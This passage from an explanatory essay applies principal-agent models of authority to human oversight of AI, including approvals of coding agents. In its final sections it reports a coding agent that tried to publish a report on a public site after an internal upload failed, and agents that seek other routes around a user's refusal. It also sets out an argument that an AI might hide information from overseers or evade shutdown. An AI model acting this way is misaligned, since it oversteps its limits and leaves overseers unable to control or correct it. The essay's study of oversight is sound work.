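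Wharton also recommends specialised AI, which is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. Suppose an AI is wrong 1% of the time overall, but all its errors fall in one tenth of the tasks, and everyone knows which tasks those are. The error rate there is 10%, so the firm can offer a bonus of 5 on those tasks and leave the rest unchecked. The firm catches as many errors as before, and the average amount it pays per task drops from 49.75 to about 0.48.

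### Paying for effort or weakening the AI

Sentinels give the firm the benefit of a weaker AI without most of the harm. If the firm instead let the error rate on real work rise from 1% to 5% and paid the simple bonus of 10, effort would again be 0.5, but the firm would pay 9.75 per piece instead of 0.25, and 2.5% of the finished work would be wrong instead of 0.5%.

The comparison is closer when the firm can't plant errors. The manager in the earlier example searches fully or not at all, and he gives up if an AI with the final say succeeds more than half the time. If the firm weakens its AI from E = 0.7 to 0.5, it gets 86. To make him search alongside the stronger AI, it must instead offer a bonus that he values at about 0.53, which costs the firm 10.7 each time.

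- If it pays the bonus on every good hire, it gets 81.6.
- If it pays only for applicants he finds after the AI has failed, it gets 89.0.

Paying the manager a bonus is therefore better than weakening the AI only if the firm can tell what he found from what the AI found. In this example, the firm could also get 86 by giving him the final say, without a bonus or a weaker AI.

A firm might also charge workers for using AI. Qi and Wang find that making workers bear part of the AI's running cost leads them to put more effort into each project. Passing on the full cost can raise profit when the AI is cheap or small. When the AI is more expensive, the firm should bear more of the cost so that workers keep using it.

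### An experiment with bonuses for independent decisions

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether bonuses make people rely less on AI. The 180 online participants had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could either accept the answer or choose from 16 categories themselves. People generally did better than the AI on a third of the images, the AI did better on another third, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

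Each participant had one of three pay schemes, all with a maximum payout of £1.80:

- **Standard pay:** 6p for every correct answer.
- **Fixed bonus:** 3p for a correct answer, plus 3p if the participant had chosen to solve the image alone.
- **Targeted bonus:** 3p for a correct answer, plus 6p for solving it alone, but only on images where the AI had low confidence.

| | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
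|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people do better than the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance on the AI, but the fixed bonus did not improve accuracy. Many participants chose to solve an image themselves but then gave the AI's answer. They did this 45% of the time with the fixed bonus, 32% with the targeted bonus and 17% with standard pay. A firm that pays people for not accepting AI advice may therefore get work that only appears independent.

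The targeted bonus directed effort to where it was most useful, but it also made people reject good AI advice more often. Holstein and colleagues report a statistically significant effect on overall accuracy, after giving more weight to participants whose accuracy they could measure more precisely. But the gain was only one percentage point, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, which would normally be too small to detect with 60 people per group. The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images completed gives roughly 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay.

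The experiment shows that bonuses change how people use AI, but it doesn't test Bastani and Cachon's paradox. The AI made many mistakes on these images, so participants had frequent chances to improve on it.

### When effort maintains the worker's skill

The calculations so far assume that searching less today does not make the manager a worse searcher tomorrow. Aouad and colleagues allow for such a loss of skill, and the standing example can illustrate how it might happen. Let *h* be the manager's skill, equal to 1 if he has always worked without AI, and let his cost of effort be e²/(2h). Suppose half of his skill comes from training and lasts, while the other half depends on practice, so that in the long run h = 0.5 + 0.5 × e/0.8. With E at 0.5, the long-run results are:

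| | AI decides | Manager decides |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's payoff if skill stays at 1 | 68 | 74 |
| Skill after it adjusts | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Effort after skill adjusts | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Firm's payoff after skill adjusts | 62.0 | 69.2 |

Without an AI, the firm gets 72. At first the AI helps a firm that leaves the final say with its manager, but once his skill has declined, the firm is worse off than if it had never installed the AI. Removing the AI would not immediately restore the payoff of 72, because a manager whose skill has dropped to 0.8 would at first choose an effort of 0.64, and the firm would get 57.6.

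The example assumes that he ignores his future skill when he decides how hard to search. If he cared about it, he would search harder. If he changes jobs, he and his next employer bear part of the loss, so the firm that installed the AI has too little reason to prevent it.

Evidence of such losses is still limited. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes an essay-writing experiment in which people who had used a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. But Kallel and El Louadi note that the study was small and short, and that it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

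### When effort adds to shared knowledge

A doctor who works out a difficult case learns about her patient and may also learn something that helps other doctors. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a model in which effort produces both kinds of knowledge, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, AI gives people advice about their own cases, so they work less and add less to what everyone knows.

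A good decision in the model requires an accurate estimate of something general, such as how a disease works, and of something specific to the case. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by its variance. Let X be the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of what a person knows about her own case. G(X) and G(Y) are the probabilities that each estimate is close enough to be useful. In a simple version, where a decision has value only if both estimates are good enough, the main equations are:

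- Knowledge of the case: Y = Y₀ + e + A
- Person's payoff: G(X)G(Y) − eᵏ/k
- General knowledge in the next period: 1/[D + 1/(X + Ne)]

Y₀ is what she knows at the start, A is the accuracy of the AI's advice, and k, which is above 1, sets how steeply the cost of effort rises. N measures how many people pool what they learn. D measures how quickly general knowledge goes out of date, as when new diseases appear.

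More general knowledge makes effort more worthwhile, because knowing the details of a patient's case is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the disease. More accurate AI advice makes effort less worthwhile. Each person has little effect on the group's general knowledge, so she ignores her contribution to it.

The next table shows where the model settles in the long run when Y₀ = 1, D = 0.25, N = 10 and the cost is e²/2. These choices are only for illustration.

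| AI accuracy (A) | Effort | Chance the general estimate is good enough | Chance the case estimate is good enough | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.171 | 83% | 72% | 0.585 |
| 1 | 0.075 | 76% | 85% | 0.646 |
| 2 | 0.034 | 69% | 92% | 0.630 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 45% | 99% | 0.448 |

The payoff is highest when the AI's accuracy is intermediate. If an AI with an accuracy of 5 suddenly became available, its first users would get a payoff of 0.82, because they would still have the general knowledge that earlier people had built up. As that knowledge went out of date, later users' payoffs would fall to 0.448, below the 0.585 that people had without AI.

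Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run welfare generally has a single peak of this kind if people start with enough knowledge of their own cases (a Y₀ of at least about 0.41). In some cases the best accuracy is zero.

### When general knowledge collapses

General knowledge can also disappear entirely. Whether this becomes a trap depends on the responsiveness of effort, which is ε = 1/(k − 1) in this model. When the stock of general knowledge, X, is very small, keeping it from shrinking takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X raised to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, the effort they choose falls faster than the effort needed as X falls, so a small stock shrinks towards zero.

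If the AI's accuracy is below a certain threshold, a society that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. Above the threshold, general knowledge disappears however much the society starts with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this *knowledge collapse*. Advice about individual cases remains accurate, but nobody has the general knowledge needed to use it.

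If ε is below 4, as in the table, there is no such trap. Better AI still reduces general knowledge, but gradually.

In Athey and colleagues' model, the owner bears the loss when a more reliable AI does harm, so she has a reason to avoid using it. In the model of shared knowledge, every user gains from more accurate advice at the existing level of general knowledge, and one user's effort is too small to protect that level. No user therefore has a reason to choose a weaker AI, even if everyone doing so would eventually make them all better off.

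Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider regulation. The MIT Stone Center summarises their policy as a temporary moratorium on AI that gives such advice, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The moratorium is necessary only if general knowledge has fallen too low to recover under the cap. It works only if people would rebuild that knowledge once the AI was gone, so even a complete ban will not help if it comes too late.

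A cap could be difficult to set safely. As N becomes very large, the best accuracy approaches 1/k of the level at which knowledge collapses. With ε = 5, k is 1.2, so the best accuracy is about 83% of that level. A regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter could therefore cause the collapse.

The other remedy is to help people share what they learn, which always raises welfare in the model. AI could do some of this, but Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* that an AI that combines people's knowledge does not reliably improve learning if it updates too quickly. Systems trained on local or specialised data did better than a single global one.

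### How convincing is the knowledge model?

Kallel and El Louadi's most serious objection is that nobody has measured how strongly effort responds to reward. With a threshold of 4, a 1% fall in the reward for effort would have to reduce effort by more than 4% to cause a sudden collapse. In the standing example, the figure is 1. Doctors and lawyers also have professional standards, legal liability and reputations to maintain, so their effort may respond even less. A sudden collapse therefore depends on a strong assumption, though the gradual loss of knowledge does not.

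Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how much effort falls when AI becomes more accurate. This would be useful, but ε in the original model measures how effort responds to its reward, so the result could not be compared directly with the threshold of 4.

They also argue that AI itself can produce general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has added to biologists' shared knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues had already considered an extension in which AI supplies a fixed amount of new general knowledge. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. The disagreement is about whether AI's contribution grows as its advice improves. If it grows fast enough to replace what people no longer contribute, better AI can increase general knowledge. This seems most likely in fields such as mathematics, where computers can check new results.

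AI may also make it easier to share what people learn, for example by helping a programmer turn a solution into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues show that general knowledge still vanishes as AI accuracy rises without limit, unless sharing improves fast enough to offset the fall in effort.

The available evidence concerns one part of the process, people's contributions to shared knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi cite research that found that activity on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. That fits the prediction that people will contribute less. But some of the discussion may have moved to private chats and company websites, and people may have used the time they saved to contribute elsewhere.

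In the original equations, the AI's accuracy stays fixed as general knowledge declines, and its advice becomes less valuable because people lack the knowledge to apply it. Another of their proposed tests is therefore less useful. It relies on their claim that the model predicts AI recommendations will eventually become less accurate, but continued accuracy would not refute the model.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model replaces each group of people with an identical new one, leaving out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. She argues that including these would change the results on stability. If some older experts kept learning and teaching no matter how good AI became, their steady contribution would act in the equations like a fixed supply of knowledge from AI. General knowledge could still fall to a low level, but it would not disappear.

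Acemoglu and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to either criticism. Kallel and El Louadi doubt that governments could enforce a cap on accuracy, even if the model is right, because no developer wants to weaken its own product and no leading country wants to hold back its own AI industry. They think that rules for particular professions are more realistic and that better ways of sharing human knowledge are more promising than a cap.

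## When the human holds the right to decide and the AI holds the knowledge

Athey and colleagues treat the AI as the superior, but many AI systems now work as subordinates. A programmer tells a coding agent what she wants, the agent proposes a command, and she approves or refuses it. She has formal authority, but the AI often has more information about the proposal.

The 1997 model covers this case if the two parties swap places. The AI becomes the agent and has a fixed chance *e* of learning what the projects are worth, which takes it no effort. The human becomes the superior, or overseer, and her own chance *E* of learning this depends on her effort. Suppose at first that she also receives the whole payoff, like an owner who does her own hiring with an AI recruiter.

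### A better AI leads her to check less

As in the 1997 model, the overseer's payoff is EB + (1 − E)eαB − G(E), and she checks until

(1 − αe)B = G′(E).

A higher e therefore leads her to check less. The table uses α = 0.9 and the earlier search cost of 64E².

| AI's success rate (e) | Overseer's chance of being informed (E) | AI's choice goes ahead | Average value of the decision | Overseer's payoff after the cost of checking |
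|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0% | 78.1 | 39.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 20% | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 63% | 78.1 | 75.1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 92% | 90.8 | 90.4 |

She signs every offer in all four rows. In the last one, the AI has real authority over 92% of the vacancies.

### Why she still gains

Suppose e rises by a small amount Δ. If she checked as much as before, she would receive a proposal in an extra share Δ of the cases where she knows nothing herself. That is worth (1 − E)αBΔ to her.

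She will in fact check a little less. Each unit of E that she gives up costs her (1 − αe)B in worse decisions and saves her G′(E) in effort. She had chosen E so that these two amounts were equal, so a small cut makes no difference to her payoff. The full gain is therefore

(1 − E)αB per unit of e,

which is positive whenever α is. Economists call this an *envelope argument*.

Large improvements help her too. If e rose from 0.4 to 0.8 and she kept E at 0.5, her payoff would rise from 52 to 70. It rises to 75.1 instead because she chooses to check less.

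The decisions can still get worse. Their average value falls from 78.1 with no AI to 68 at e = 0.4, and recovers only at e = 0.8. The owner is still better off, because she saves more in effort than she loses in results. But suppose an official vets applications for the public and bears the effort of checking. Even if she values a good decision at the full 100, an AI with e = 0.4 leaves the public worse off by 10.1. A better AI can therefore do harm only when one person checks and another bears the loss, like the manager and the firm in the model of Athey and colleagues.

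Huang and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their model of workers who may check an AI's output. If the worker and the institution have the same gains, losses and costs, access to AI never lowers the institution's payoff.

Giving the checker a share of the loss helps somewhat. In the experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice, and their accuracy improved. But the advice sharply reduced how often they declined to answer, whatever the stakes.

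Owners who check their own AI may still impose risks on others. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that buy both AI capacity and verification, where the AI diverts some of its capacity to raising a proxy score. When the firms share no common risk, they buy too much AI rather than too little verification. Welfare would rise if they all cut verification slightly together, and also if they moved a little of their spending from AI capacity to verification.

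### When the gain disappears

The envelope argument requires the AI's proposals to have positive value on average. If a coding agent's commands gain 90 in 99 cases out of 100 and lose 10,000 in the other, the average is a loss of 10.9, so α is below zero. An overseer who knows this refuses every command she has not checked and gets 39.1, the same as with no AI. A more capable AI then doesn't help her, and it hurts her only if she approves unchecked commands anyway or it acts before she can refuse. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that the chance of a very bad decision by the agent is a reason for the superior to keep the right to decide.

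She can also misjudge α. Suppose she believes the AI's proposals are worth 90 when they are really worth 30. She checks as little as in the table, and her payoff peaks at only 40.1, when e = 0.31. Once e passes 0.62, her payoff falls below 39.1, which is what she would get without AI. At e = 1 she gets 35.1, whereas with correct beliefs she would have checked more and received 49.1. Underrating the AI is safer because, although she wastes effort on checking, a more capable AI still never lowers her payoff.

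Mistakes about α may also last longer when the AI is good, because she learns what its proposals are worth mainly by checking them, and at e = 1 she is informed about only 8% of the vacancies.

The argument also assumes that checking will take her no more effort than before. But human inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so verifying a very accurate AI can take more effort than verifying a mediocre one (*Flow-by-Flow*, 2026). Her skill may also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI agents wears down the judgement and attention that oversight requires. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) connects the model of Athey and colleagues to what alignment researchers call *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that outpace the people evaluating them.

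In the standing example, it matters most that checking becomes harder when the AI is of middling ability. Being able to check adds 16 to the human's payoff at e = 0.4 but only about 3 at e = 0.8. If an improvement from 0.8 to 0.9 made checking impossible, she would still gain, because unchecked proposals would bring her 81, but if an improvement from 0.4 to 0.5 did so, her payoff would fall from 52 to 45. When errors are rare but very harmful, checking can stay valuable at much higher success rates.

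### Could the power to intervene discourage an AI?

So far we have treated the AI's success rate as independent of the overseer. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) asked what follows if it depends on the overseer. They compare the reward function that guides an AI's training to an employment contract. Neither can cover every situation, so some divergence between what the AI pursues and what people want is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". In the authority model, this means α and β will be below one.

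Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield then apply the 1997 result to AI, suggesting that a human who has both the right to intervene and the knowledge to do so may weaken an AI's incentive to gather information. In earlier models of human control, the AI predicted intervention from people's past behavior. They point out that its prediction should also depend on what it believes people know, which could give it a reason to keep information from them. They suggest that the *off-switch game*, a model of a robot that can disable its own off switch, can also describe whether the robot would tell a human what she needs to know to use the switch. Designers would then have to balance informing overseers against limiting the effect of that knowledge on the AI's performance.

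The 1997 condition for sharing information is that β exceeds e. An AI that succeeds 95% of the time would therefore share only if the human's favourite project were worth more than 95% as much to it as its own favourite. The more capable the AI, the closer its aims must be to the human's before it has a reason to share.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also see a possible use for the conflict. A badly aligned AI loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one, so willingness to ask for human input might be a sign of alignment. They warn that counting requests would not be enough, because an AI could choose to ask only when it expected agreement or had little to lose. They apply these ideas to "strongly strategic" systems, which could resist changes to their rewards or evade shutdown. In 2018, they called this part of their analysis speculative.

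### What effort could cost a trained system

A human subordinate's effort, given by (1 − E)b = g′(e), depends on a private benefit (b), the burden of searching (g) and the expected chance of being overruled (E), and a trained AI may have none of these.

*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) lists immunity to fatigue among the ways AI systems differ from people. The owner, rather than the AI, pays for computing. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that realigning an AI's incentives requires either understanding what "motivates" it or assuming that it responds to incentives as people do.

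Training can nevertheless create a close equivalent of this discouragement. Suppose a developer rewards a hiring AI with 0.8 each time its own choice goes ahead and subtracts e²/2 for the computing it uses. If people overrule it in half of the training cases, the highest-scoring effort is 0.4, the same as the manager's under a superior with E = 0.5. The developer could instead score every proposal, including those that people replaced. The factor 1 − E then disappears, and the highest-scoring effort is 0.8. A firm can't do this for a manager whose reward is an easier working life, because it doesn't control that reward. A developer controls the AI's reward, so she can remove the discouragement without giving up the right to overrule.

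After training, checking an AI's work more closely would change its effort only if it had learned to respond to signs of being checked. The analogy with a human subordinate is therefore strongest for an AI that predicts when people will intervene and adjusts its behaviour accordingly.

Many human subordinates in Fehr and colleagues' card game stopped searching, but current coding agents seem to have a different problem. After a refusal, a coding agent tends to try something else. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, one interviewee had refused several requests and could not tell whether the agent's next approach still respected the limit they had set. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar case in which the company's own coding agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then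 tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

*The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) argues that an AI agent has no interest in authority for its own sake, and that power passes to whoever designs and configures it. The AI can still have real authority in the sense of the 1997 model, which depends on who is informed, not on who wants control. But the paper's argument implies that the overseer may unknowingly be approving the choices of a third party, the designer.

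### Choosing from the AI's shortlist

An AI can also influence a decision by choosing which options people see. *Towards Selection as Power* (2026) calls this *selection power* and distinguishes it from the authority to act. An AI has selection power if it alone can rank options, frame the reasons for them, or leave out acceptable ones. Giving a human a final veto does not remove this power, because she can only reject options she has seen.

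Suppose the AI shows the owner a list of two applicants, one worth 90 to her and the other 60. She studies both and correctly picks the first. Another applicant, worth 100 to her, is not on the list. She could find him only by searching outside it, and her search condition implies that she will seldom do so if the AI is good.

A shortlist can still improve decisions when the AI's objective matches the human's. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about fighting wildfires. For some of them, an AI narrowed the actions available at each step, and the player chose among those that remained. Players with this help scored about 30% higher than players without it, and over 2% higher than the AI alone. The system also tuned how much choice to leave people. A firm could copy this tuning only if it could score results as clearly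 as a game does.

Giving the human more options does not always help. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) compares an AI assistant that offers a shopper two products with an AI agent that picks one for her approval. In the model, a shopper who compares two products gives too much weight to whichever feature stands out. Approving a single product avoids that distortion, but it also means she doesn't compare products herself.

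The priorities behind a recommendation may come from the company that sells the AI. *Behavioural feasible set* tested four language models on 20 business dilemmas, such as whether to halt a food production line when contamination is legal but rising. Each dilemma had one option that fitted the usual aims of safety training and one that favoured the business. The experiment then added pressure from shareholders, a crisis or competitors, and counted how often a model that had favoured the first option switched to the second:

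| Model | Switched under pressure |
|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 66.7% |
| Llama after alignment training | 8.8% |
| GPT | 25.0% |
| Claude | 1.7% |

The results show that a firm's stated circumstances may barely affect a recommendation, and that the choice of supplier matters. They do not show that firms get bad advice, because refusing to switch was often the better answer and the models were small ones from 2024 and 2025. In a second test, the two Llama versions ranked groups by priority. Training cut the share of rankings that put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share that put customers first from 8% to 42%. A manager who accepts such rankings without checking has partly adopted the supplier's priorities.

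### When approval becomes a formality

The best data on approvals come from coding agents, which ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness. To test attention directly, the company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

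An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for many users, though sessions return to manual approval after repeated blocks. While the automated check is on, the human has given up the formal right to approve each command as well as the real authority over it.

The experiment probably understates how carefully developers check their own work, because the testers used an environment built for the study, where a bad command could not harm them. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion as the experiment, but more weakly, because users chose their own settings. Among sessions already flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those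 with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

Real users have lost files this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of damage by AI agents and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it cannot show how often approval fails.

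Approving requests without reading them can be sensible for the person who does it. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading a request properly takes ten seconds. A developer who reads them all spends about 28 hours for each dangerous command she meets. If the damage would take her a day to repair, it makes sense for her not to read them. If the command would delete her employer's customer records, the loss falls on other people too, and she checks less than they need her to. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* also approved requests out of fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals does not prove that they trusted the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could reinforce poor oversight. This would happen if AI developers treated such approvals as considered judgements.

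Even a well-informed overseer may approve as a formality if refusing is burdensome. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a workplace study, describes management systems whose recommendations staff are expected to follow unless they can justify not doing so. One participant compared such a system to "a new manager". In the running example, an informed owner gains 10 by replacing the AI's choice with her own. If the effort of writing the justification outweighs that gain, she will always accept the AI's choice.

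Users can approve fewer of an AI agent's individual steps without overseeing it less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* summarises a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step but interrupted it more often. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of requests to run a single command. Users may therefore pay more attention when an agent asks for approval less often and about larger decisions. But users can reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the 39% rate does not show that they would notice a dangerous one.
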